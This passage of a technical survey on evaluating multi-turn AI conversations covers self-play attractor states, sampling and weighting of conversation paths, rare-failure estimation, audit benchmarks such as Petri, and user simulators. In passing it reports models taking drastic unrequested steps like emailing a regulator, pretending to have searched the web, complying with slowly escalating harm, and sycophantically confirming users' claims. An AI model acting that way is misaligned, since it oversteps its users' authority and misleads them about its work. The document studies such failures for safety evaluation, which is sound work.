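Part of that success comes from the test itself, because a model that has just read that it has no preferences can easily give the answer the judge rewards when next asked about its favourite language. On other formatting tasks, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange that didn't mention the model's character worked just as well. The interruption and the example may therefore account for much of the improvement.

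Repeating a reminder may add little. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* reports a small experiment with 12-turn conversations. Periodic grounding lowered the model's tendency to confirm users' claims by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, but the experiment found no difference between periodic grounding and describing the model's character once. If instructions faded quickly, repetition should have helped more, though 12 turns may be too few to show this.

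Testers can give a model a reminder without meaning to. If a tester stops every ten turns to ask the bookkeeper's chatbot whether it is an AI, the question may pull it back towards its default behaviour, and she would then record less drift than if she hadn't asked. Asking the question on a copy of the conversation, as in *ContextEcho*, avoids this.

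## Where models go when they talk to each other

In self-play, two copies of the same model talk to each other. No user chooses the subject or decides when to stop, so the conversation shows where the model's own habits lead. Self-play also matters for ordinary tests in which one model plays the user, because those are conversations between two models too.

### From philosophy to near-silence

The best-known case is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published with the model in 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic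 called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations of 30 turns each, an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The card does not define a turn, so each conversation may have had 30 messages or 60. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The card gives the 90% figure only for the talk about consciousness, though some later accounts apply it to the whole progression.

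When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks, but they usually stopped before the emoji and the silence. The pattern also appeared outside self-play. In automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

Later Claude models end their self-play conversations differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of those with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Mythos Preview also tends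 to wind down conversations with users sooner than they expect, so self-play may exaggerate a tendency that also appears with users.

Conversations between other companies' models end in different ways. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that started from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and keep refining them. When the opening prompt asked them to talk about climbing, they began normally but ended up repeating "Grades are local".

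### Measuring where debates end

These descriptions depend on someone reading the transcripts and naming what they see. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping measured how conversations ended instead. They staged debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, telling one side to support a position and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired a model with itself (self-play), and others paired two different models (mixed play). Each debate ran for 20 turns. A turn seems to include one message from each side, since Ko and Geiping compare the two models' responses within a turn, so a debate had about 40 messages.

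They converted each response into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Without this step, two responses could look similar just because both were about school uniforms. They treated the last response in each debate as its endpoint and compared the self-play endpoints of eight models. (Claude Opus 4.5 ran for only ten turns, to save money.)

Their *basin separation score* compares the distance from a model's endpoints to those of its nearest rival with the spread of its own endpoints:

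S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A), taking the minimum over all other models B

Here W(A) is the average squared distance between model A's endpoints and their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping interpret a value above 1 to mean that the nearest other model's endpoints are further away than the model's own spread. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

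But the score can't fall below 1, and two indistinguishable models score 2. For example, if two models both have endpoints at −1 and +1 on a line, the centre is 0 and W is 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score equals 1 + D/W(A), where D is the average squared distance from the rival's endpoints to A's centre. By that measure, half the models were not clearly separate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's endpoints were on average closer to the centres of Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus than those models' own endpoints were.

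A silhouette score gives better evidence. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when endpoints are closer to others from the same model than to those from a different model. Ko and Geiping obtained 0.07 on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which is low, but shuffling the model labels almost never produced a score as high (p < .001). The models tend to end in different regions, but those regions overlap a great deal.

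Two checks suggest that the regions don't come only from the debate format or from chance in a single run. Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role, and the paths still separated by model. They also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and the runs returned to similar regions. They plot both results but don't report a number for how closely the repeated runs agreed.

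The models also kept to their opposing roles less over time. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. By the end of a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were thanking and praising each other and had almost stopped arguing.

### Some models pull harder than others

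In mixed play, Ko and Geiping asked how far each model moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. If *s* is a model's self-play endpoint on a topic and *m* is its endpoint in the mixed debate, the pull on model A is

α = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means that A did not move towards its partner, and 1 means that it moved the full distance. Suppose two models end at 0 and 10 on a line in self-play, and at 3 and 4 when they debate each other. The first moved 3 of the 10 units towards its partner, a pull of 0.3, and the second moved 6, a pull of 0.6. The first has the greater influence because its partner moved further.

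Across 17 pairs, the two models ended 23.6% closer together on average than their self-play endpoints were. Part of this may be because two models in the same debate respond to the same points, rather than because they influence each other's style.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and it drew all five of its partners towards itself more than they drew it. The difference was clear for four of them but could be due to chance for Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with a pull of 0.67, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence of how it would respond to other partners.

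The measure also tends to show some pull when there is none. A second self-play debate would not end exactly where the first did, and on average the formula counts this random difference as movement towards the partner. Models whose endings vary more between runs can therefore seem easier to influence.

The wording of the responses also supports the result for Claude Haiku, without relying on this formula. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning mobile phones, it asked whether the two sides had really tested their agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began making similar comments. On average, the share of such commentary from Haiku's partners was 15 percentage points higher than when they talked to copies of themselves. Half of Anthropic's open-ended conversations between copies of Haiku 4.5 were also mainly about the conversation itself, which points to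 the same habit.

### Why conversations settle

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander (2025) suggests that a slight bias grows because each copy builds on what the other has just written. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. A person who gave a flat answer or changed the subject would interrupt the process. This explanation fits the conversations that ended after about seven turns, before the more extreme behaviour appeared.

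Repetition doesn't amplify everything, though. When Ko and Geiping didn't assign sides to the models, the models' stated opinions settled at different levels instead of growing steadily more extreme.

Ko and Geiping also suggest that, without a human partner, a model's character may fall back on the mode that training reinforced most. The repeated thanks and offers of help in some transcripts do look like exaggerated assistant manners. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* proposes nearly the opposite, that long self-play takes a model so far from familiar chats that it reverts to the plain text prediction it learned before assistant training.

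The experiments in that post with Olmo, a model available at several stages of training, give some support to the idea that assistant training plays a role. After training on example answers, copies of the model often repeated stock offers of help word for word. Late in reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, four of five conversations ended in meditative phrases. The final versions had no single characteristic ending. Each version had only five conversations, so the differences could partly be chance. The experimenter acknowledges not having run many seeds in the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*.

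Training could supply the bias, and repetition could amplify it. To separate these effects, a researcher could rewrite one copy's messages in a flat style before the other copy receives them. The extreme ending should become rare if amplification is the cause, but should still appear if the model is falling back on a trained mode.

### Whether these are attractors

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays in. Claude Opus 4 comes fairly close to meeting the condition about starting points, since it reached similar endings from different prompts and sometimes from assigned tasks. Loops of identical messages come closest to being states that the models stay in, because each repetition gives them more of the same text to continue.

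The debates provide weaker evidence. Ko and Geiping used only the last response as the endpoint, so they can't tell whether a conversation had stopped drifting. Their other measurements suggest that many had not, since the responses were still getting further from the opening topic at the end. If the debates had been converging, the endpoints for different topics should also have moved closer together, but the spread between topics shrank for three models and grew for five. Ko and Geiping use both "attractor" and "attractor-like", but for conversations of this length the evidence supports only "attractor-like".

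A stronger test would run several times as long and interrupt the conversation after it seemed to settle, to see whether it returned to the same state. The nearest existing evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 was building a branching decision procedure again by turn 22 even though its system prompt forbade it to design frameworks. With the same ban and an opening about climbing, it stayed on climbing in three runs, although it analysed each movement in the technical way it usually analyses protocols.

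### Why human calls look different

Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 began with similar greetings, as did the video calls between strangers that Schmidt and colleagues studied. The strangers then moved on to many different subjects, while most of the Claude conversations ended in much the same place.

This comparison overstates how uniform models are, because the 200 calls involved many people and the 200 self-play conversations all involved the same model. A fairer human comparison would be one person talking to a twin 200 times, which nobody has tried. When Ko and Geiping compared different models, the paths moved apart after a shared opening, as the human calls did.

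The callers could also end their conversations, but the models in self-play could not. Many self-play transcripts finish with single emoji, blank messages or repeated farewells, which look like closings. Two people who had to keep talking after they had said everything might also start repeating themselves. Testers should therefore record the first message that looks like a closing, and not treat everything after it as ordinary drift.

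### When a model plays the user

Telling a model to play the user does not remove these effects. In one trial in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a copy of Grok played a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet. The conversation moved to fantasy football, video games and beer, and both sides ended up writing in excited capitals. When a copy of Claude played the user, the two copies exchanged farewells and heart emoji until the user described closing the laptop.

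If a simulator played the bookkeeper, her shift from invoices to the model's inner life might therefore reflect the simulator's habits, the target model's habits or the way the two combine. It would not be evidence that real bookkeepers tend to change the subject that way. Another problem is that some models influence their conversation partners more than others do. A simulator like Claude Haiku could make many target models comment on the conversation, while a more easily influenced simulator might follow each target's lead and make the targets look more different from one another.

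A *simulator-swap check* can reveal how much depends on this choice:

1. Keep the target model, its system prompt, the user's profile and the opening message the same.
2. Run the test with at least three simulators from different companies, including one from the target model's own family if possible.
3. Repeat each pairing many times, and allow the simulator to end the conversation.
4. Record the path separately from the target model's failures.
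5. Compare the differences between simulators with the differences between repeated runs of the same simulator.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks about the model's inner life in 30 of 40 runs when a close relative of the target model plays her, but in only eight of 40 with each of the other two simulators. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so whether the conversation reaches this subject depends heavily on which model plays the user. If she asks about it in about 30 runs with each of the three simulators, the cause is more likely to be the target model or the profile. Changing the target model as well would help show which.

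Lu and colleagues took a similar precaution by using three different models as simulated users, and drift differed between topics in the same way with each. They assigned the topics and measured only how far the target models drifted, so this doesn't show whether the simulators would have chosen the same topics themselves.

Simulators may agree with each other because they share habits from similar training, such as thanking the other party or continuing long after a person would have left. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that people would behave the same way. Only a comparison with human conversations can reveal a habit that all the simulators share.

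## Choosing which conversation paths to test

A model that plays the user will default to its usual patterns unless the tester specifies a path, so testers need a basis outside the model for choosing paths. They can sample conversations the way national opinion surveys sample people. Survey researchers define the population they want to describe, divide it into groups, draw people from each group, and weight each group by its real size.

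### Fixing the population and the purpose

The population is the full set of conversations that the result will apply to. For the bookkeeper's chatbot, it might be English conversations on the consumer app that open with a work task and reach at least turn 21. A different product, group of users or range of lengths would give a different failure rate.

The *sampling frame* is the list the tester draws from, and it rarely matches the population. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, along with Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. They acknowledge that their estimates describe only the remaining conversations. If people save their most private conversations for Temporary Chats, the frame underrepresents those conversations.

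A tester also has to choose whether to count replies, conversations or people. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random, which gives long conversations more weight but works well for estimating how many replies will fail. To estimate how many conversations or people a failure will affect, the tester should sample conversations or people instead.

The purpose then determines how many to draw from each group. Hicke and Tomlinson took two samples from the same Copilot logs. To follow the user population over time, they drew about 1,000 conversations at random from each day. To compare light and heavy users, they drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and a similar number with 50 or more. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a random draw would have contained very few heavy users. Each group with a given range of active days is a *stratum*,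 and drawing a set number from each is *stratified sampling*. This gives every stratum enough cases to study, but the sample doesn't resemble the population unless the tester weights it.

### Turning a conversation into a series of states

To sample paths, a tester needs a compact way to describe them. One option is to cut each conversation into blocks of equal length and give each block a *state*, a label for what most of its turns are about. Counting the moves between states gives a transition matrix, like the one for topics in the video calls. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) builds one this way for users' emotional states. It includes a proof that the matrix is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the probabilities that make the observed sequence most likely.

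*A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems* (2025) finds the states by clustering similar utterances and uses a language model to name each cluster. Clustering may reveal subjects a tester would not have thought of, but it may also group a request for a poem about loneliness with a confession of loneliness. For a safety test, it is usually better to define states by the failures they might lead to. Emotional talk and questions about the model's own nature should have separate states, because they move some models furthest from their default.

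Most estimation problems come from rare states. If the logs contain only 40 blocks of talk about the AI, and 28 of them lead to another such block, the estimated probability of staying on that topic is 0.70, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.55 and 0.82. Labelling errors also matter more for rare states. If 3.6% of blocks are about the AI and 82.6% are about a task, a classifier that finds every block about the AI but also puts 2% of the task blocks in that category will be wrong about nearly a third of the blocks it puts there.

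If a new product has no logs, conversations between people can suggest how gradually subjects change and how long people stay on one, but the order in which strangers raise topics reflects the process of getting acquainted. These conversations also contain nothing like a user asking a chatbot whether it exists when the window is closed. The tester has to guess the probability of that transition, and should repeat the calculation with a low and a high value. Public chat logs are closer to what the product's users will do, although they over-represent programmers and heavy users.

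### An example with three states

Suppose a tester uses three states: task (T), personal (P) and talk about the AI itself (M). Each block has ten turns. The invented probabilities are:

| From | To T | To P | To M |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| P | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Every conversation starts in T. Two blocks later, in turns 21 to 30, it can be in M by three paths: T–T–M (0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%), T–P–M (0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%) or T–M–M (0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4%), which total 3.6%. The same calculation gives 13.8% for P and 82.6% for T.

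A random sample of 1,500 such conversations would contain only about 54 in M. The tester instead takes 500 conversations from each state, has the target model write the next reply in each conversation, and counts the failures.

| State | Natural share | Tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 82.6% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.165% |
| P | 13.8% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.276% |
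| M | 3.6% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.360% |
| All | 100% | 1,500 | 61 | 4.07% (raw) | 0.80% (weighted) |

The weighted rate of 0.80% estimates how often the next reply will fail in real conversations of this length. The 10% rate for M applies to someone who is already asking the model about itself, and a developer can use it to see where a fix would help most. The raw rate of 4.07% describes only this test set. If the tester had taken 1,000 conversations in M and 250 in each of the other states, the same model would have scored about 7%.

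The raw rate can also rank models wrongly. Suppose a second model fails 5, 10 and 20 times on the same 1,500 conversations. Its raw rate of 2.33% makes it look safer than the first model, but its weighted rate is higher, at 1.25%, because it fails five times as often in the ordinary task talk that makes up most conversations.

Sampling the same number of conversations from each state works well for comparing states but is not ideal for estimating the overall failure rate. One more failure in T would raise the weighted rate from 0.80% to 0.97%, while one more in M would raise it by less than 0.01 percentage points. The overall estimate is most precise when each state's sample size is proportional to its natural share times the standard deviation of its outcomes. With these failure rates, that means about 830 conversations in T, 430 in P and 240 in M.

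The same matrix shows how a failure rate can rise without any behavioural drift. By turns 51 to 60, the shares are 70.1% for T, 23.3% for P and 6.6% for M. If the failure rate in each state stays the same, the weighted rate rises to 1.27% because more conversations have moved to riskier subjects.

The three states so far don't allow for conversations ending. A tester can add "ended" as a fourth state, which matters if people leave some subjects sooner than others. Suppose half of the conversations in T end after each block, compared with a fifth of those in P and M. Only 26.5% of conversations are then still running in turns 21 to 30, but a larger share of their talk is personal, and their weighted failure rate is 0.93%.

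### What a chain without memory leaves out

The matrix describes a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Under this assumption, a user who has just returned to her spreadsheet after 20 turns about loneliness has the same 8% chance of moving to personal talk as one who has never mentioned her life. The bookkeeper's path, coded in blocks, is T–T–P–P–P–M, and its probability under the matrix is 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.05, or about 0.23%. If people who stay on personal matters for a long time become more likely to ask about the model, the true figure is higher.

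The chain also treats all conversations in M alike, whatever path they took to get there. Only about 56 of the 500 the tester examined would have gone through P first. If the model fails mainly after personal talk, those failures will be hard to see in the average for M, so T–P–M needs its own stratum.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's behaviour, rather than the user's subject, depends on earlier turns. They labelled each reply by whether it contained a particular behaviour, such as a refusal, and estimated how likely that label was to stay the same or change from one reply to the next. The chance of repeating a refusal plus the chance of repeating a non-refusal came to 1.57 for one set of risky questions and 1.59 for another, averaged over three models. A sum of 1 would mean that the previous reply made no difference. Replies two and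 three steps back still had an effect, but a smaller one.

Consecutive questions in this experiment were similar, which caused some of the persistence. For one model, Simhi and colleagues also held the question fixed, using only questions that had produced both outcomes. The sums were then only 1.17 and 1.05.

A tester can give the chain some memory by using pairs of blocks as states, such as "T after P". The number of probabilities to estimate then rises from 6 to 18, and with triples it reaches 54. Few logs have enough long conversations for that. Recording whether the user has said anything personal so far is a compromise that needs less data.

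### Using logs without exposing people

The counts behind a transition matrix contain no text, so a company can compute them on its own systems and release only totals. Hicke and Tomlinson used conversations that software had stripped of identifying details, and they published only figures that covered more than 200 users. Such a rule makes rare paths hard to report, and the paths that matter most for safety are often rare. In the example, T–P–M accounts for 0.4% of conversations, so a study would need more than 50,000 users with one conversation each before it could publish that figure.

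Replaying a conversation requires its text, so Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers and personal details before using any conversation, and reported only aggregate results. Outside testers cannot obtain these conversations, so the researchers also tried the public WildChat logs. Estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

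Another option is to recruit people who consent before they start and can withdraw at any time, as Jin and colleagues did. But people who know that researchers will read their conversations may leave out the material needed for a safety test, and a ten-minute task leaves little time to reach turn 60.

### When a new model changes the paths

These shares come from conversations with an older model, and they may differ for a new one because users react to what a model writes. Suppose a new model asks warmly about the bookkeeper's weekend, and the probability of moving from T to P doubles to 0.16, while that of staying in T falls to 0.82. Two blocks later, 26.1% of conversations are personal instead of 13.8%. The weighted failure rate rises from 0.80% to 1.05%, although the new model is no worse in any state.

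Changing only a model's manner can have such effects. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the chat platform Agnes AI randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one, with the same underlying model. The researchers classified user messages as carrying out a task, socialising or exploring knowledge. Over 18 days, the warm persona led to 24.2% more exchanges than the neutral one.

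It also raised a measure of transition variety in the first session by 11.8% among people who opened with a social message. Some of that increase may reflect session length, because longer sessions tend to contain more kinds of transition. People who opened with a task showed no significant change in the first session.

Williams and colleagues measured the error that comes from using old paths. They had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2 and, later, from its own conversations. If the test environment had matched the product perfectly, the largest error in any failure rate would have been about 2.5-fold. Mismatches in the environment caused much larger errors. One misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted.

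Those two models were successive versions of the same product, so a new persona or memory feature could shift the paths further. Failure rates also varied over the life of a single model, often by more than between one model and the next, which is a reason to use the most recent logs. Publishing the failure rate for each state also helps, because others can then recalculate the total once the new model's real shares are known.

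### When the test finds no failures

A test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. On a service with a million such conversations a day, that would be about 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations.

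The rule assumes that the conversations are an independent random sample from the population and that the judge catches every failure. It applies to each stratum separately, so 300 conversations about spreadsheets without a failure put no upper bound on the failure rate in M.

Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would miss about 90% of the time. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the skew.

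#### Branching from risky prefixes

One way to skew the sample is to take prefixes that look risky and generate many continuations of each. The tester needs to know two probabilities for every prefix: *p*ᵢ, its chance of selection in an ordinary random draw, and *q*ᵢ, its chance in the skewed draw. With *n* prefixes, and *f*ᵢ failures among the *b*ᵢ continuations of prefix *i*, the estimate is

rate = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) × (fᵢ/bᵢ)

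The weight *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ reduces the influence of prefixes that the tester chose more often than they occur. This keeps the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests.

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of logged prefixes as risky. The tester draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged prefixes and generates 20 continuations of each. Dividing each group's share of the logs by its share of the sample gives a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for flagged prefixes and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for unflagged ones. If 120 of the 2,000 flagged continuations and 2 of the 2,000 unflagged ones fail, the raw failure rate is 3.05%. The weighted rate is (0.04 × 120 + 1.96 × 2)/4,000, or 0.22%.

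If the tester had sampled only flagged prefixes, weighting the results could not have accounted for the failures that the classifier missed. Every prefix that can lead to a failure must have some chance of being selected.

Continuations of the same prefix resemble one another. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, then 2,000 continuations from 100 prefixes contain about as much information as 300 independent conversations, so adding prefixes usually helps more than adding continuations per prefix.

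A tester can also branch simulated conversations partway through. Each time a conversation enters M, she makes ten copies, continues them separately, and counts each as a tenth of a conversation. Of 1,000 conversations that start in T, about 36 are in M two blocks later, which gives 360 continuations. If 36 of those fail, they count as 3.6 failures in 1,000, or 0.36%, which matches M's contribution in the table above.

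#### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of weight to replies. They alter a model's activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

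Their experiments also show that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Given 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of them harmfully when they gave only their most likely reply. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The method needs access to a model's activations and output probabilities, which few outside testers have for closed models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method that searches activation space for rare events and needs similar access.

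Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast rare behaviours in a large deployment. They estimate the probability *p* that each prompt draws out a given behaviour, then study how the highest *p* grows with the number of prompts. They found that −log of the highest *p* tends to follow a power law in that number.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts triggers the behaviour in one reply out of 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 prompts triggers it in one out of 1,000. If *p* is the probability that a reply shows the behaviour, then −log *p* (using natural logarithms) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 3.89 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, and the behaviour will appear in about 2% of replies to that prompt.

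In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast a lot. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which may not be true when a new model changes the conversation paths.

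Finding realistic examples of rare failures is harder still. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion short replies from a small model to learn what its rare behaviours looked like. They then compared ways to produce such replies on purpose. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute, but the resulting failures differed from the natural ones. Fine-tuning on natural examples worked better, but only after about a million runs of the model. The replies were at most 50 tokens long and each answered a single prompt, so the problem is unlikely to be easier in long conversations.

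### What current tests sample

Existing multi-turn tests differ in which conversations they sample and whether they weight them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) builds scenarios around 809 desirable or harmful behaviours. In Petri, which Anthropic handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, an auditor model works from short written instructions called seeds. The lab's *Inspect Petri* lists the current defaults. *AuditBench* (2026) uses Petri transcripts to help investigators find behaviours hidden in a model.

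| Test | What it draws | Maximum length | How it selects or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Six scenarios per behaviour, half with teenagers | 12 turns | Every conversation counts equally |
| Petri, default settings | More than 170 seeds | About 60 turns | Scores each conversation, without natural shares |
| Petri in *AuditBench* | 106 seeds, three runs each | About 30 turns | Keeps the 50 most concerning or bizarre of about 318 |
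| Replay by Williams and colleagues | Random user messages from real chats | The original prefix plus one reply | Natural shares of the filtered traffic |

(ImpactBench counts a message and its reply as one turn, so its limit of six becomes 12 here. Petri counts the auditor's moves, some of which are simulated results from software tools.)

Ten models avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of the relevant ImpactBench conversations. This result can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs in ordinary chats, because scripted "anchors" tell the simulated user when to push back or escalate. Expert reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they rated. The anchors make models easier to compare because each model faces a more similar path. But the overall score depends partly on how many behaviours the researchers included from each area. Also, 12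 turns would end the bookkeeper's chat before she mentioned her colleague.

Petri's default length would just cover her 60 turns. Its auditor also branches, without weights, by going back to try a different message when the target model resists. If each branch has a 5% chance of failure, at least one of eight independent branches will fail 34% of the time. A report that shows only the worst branch should therefore give the number of branches. Petri's seed scenarios also change between versions. Anthropic (2026) added 70 in Petri 2.0, so an average over all the seeds now covers a different mix. Anthropic also offers Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour more closely, in which the tester sets the number of scenarios and their maximum length.

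In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to use the same amount of compute in Petri. The first let the auditor take 235 turns across several branches instead of 30 in one. The second kept a single branch and repeatedly revised each of the auditor's messages to make it more realistic. The worst branch from the first method contained more concerning behaviour than the revised conversations, but on average it was much less realistic.

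Realism also changed which failures appeared. The revised conversations were longer and more gradual, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that built up slowly within routine work, though it had refused when the original auditor stated the harm openly. GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, but it rarely did so in the realistic conversations. A test made only of blunt scenarios would have missed Claude's compliance with gradual harm and exaggerated GPT-5.5's tendency to take drastic steps.

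The replay by Williams and colleagues is the only test in the table that uses natural shares, and it stops after one reply. To estimate how often a model fails later in the bookkeeper's path, a tester could draw T–P–M prefixes from logs, weight them by how common they are, and continue each for another 30 turns with a simulated user in her place.

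## Producing the user's side of the conversation

A tester can write the bookkeeper's messages in advance, tell a language model to play her, use a model trained on real users' messages, send the messages from a recorded chat, or pay people to write them.

| Source of messages | Cost | Realism | Control | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Writing time, then almost nothing | Low after the first reply | Complete | The next message ignores what the model has just written |
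| Prompted simulator | Cents per conversation | Reacts to replies, but sounds like an assistant | High over facts, lower over manner | Too wordy, patient and forthcoming |
| Trained simulator | Under a cent per conversation, after training | Higher, for the kind of chat it learned from | Lower | Leaves out facts, wanders or stops early |
| Replay | Low, for those who have logs | Real messages | Complete | Later messages answer a different model |
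| Paid participants | Several dollars per conversation | Real people, usually playing a part | Low | Too few conversations, and large differences between people |

A script of user messages written in advance gives every model the same words, which suits a narrow question such as whether a model still follows an instruction after several changes of subject. But a script can't react to the model's replies, so it penalises models that ask good questions. If the model asks a bookkeeper which column holds the due dates, her next scripted message won't answer. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) says that pre-written user messages lead to unnatural, shallow conversations.

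### Prompted simulators are too easy to talk to

Most multi-turn tests use an ordinary chat model told to behave like a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulators with people on τ-bench, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and had 31 simulators play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Each task had three human customers, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resembled each other.

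Their *User-Sim Index* averages six scores out of 100. Four compare the customers' behaviour: their style, how much information they give at once, how they seek clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how the customers rate it. Each measure of behaviour uses the formula

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the human value. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/64.3, or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

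The simulators rarely wrote short messages or expressed anger. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators politely tried another approach. These differences inflated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with human customers but higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

The index compares averages, so it could miss differences in how much customers vary. A simulator that makes every customer slightly impatient could match the average of a population in which most people are calm and a few are furious, and safety tests often depend on those few. The human customers were also role-playing and had no real flight to lose, so actual customers may be even harder to handle.

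Better instructions don't easily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviors became more like people's, but others became less so, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, avoided role-play by starting from about 1,000 real chats in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 kinds of task. They summarised what each user wanted and had seven simulators pursue the same goal with GPT-4o-mini. Their framework, RealSim, compares the real and simulated chats on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors.

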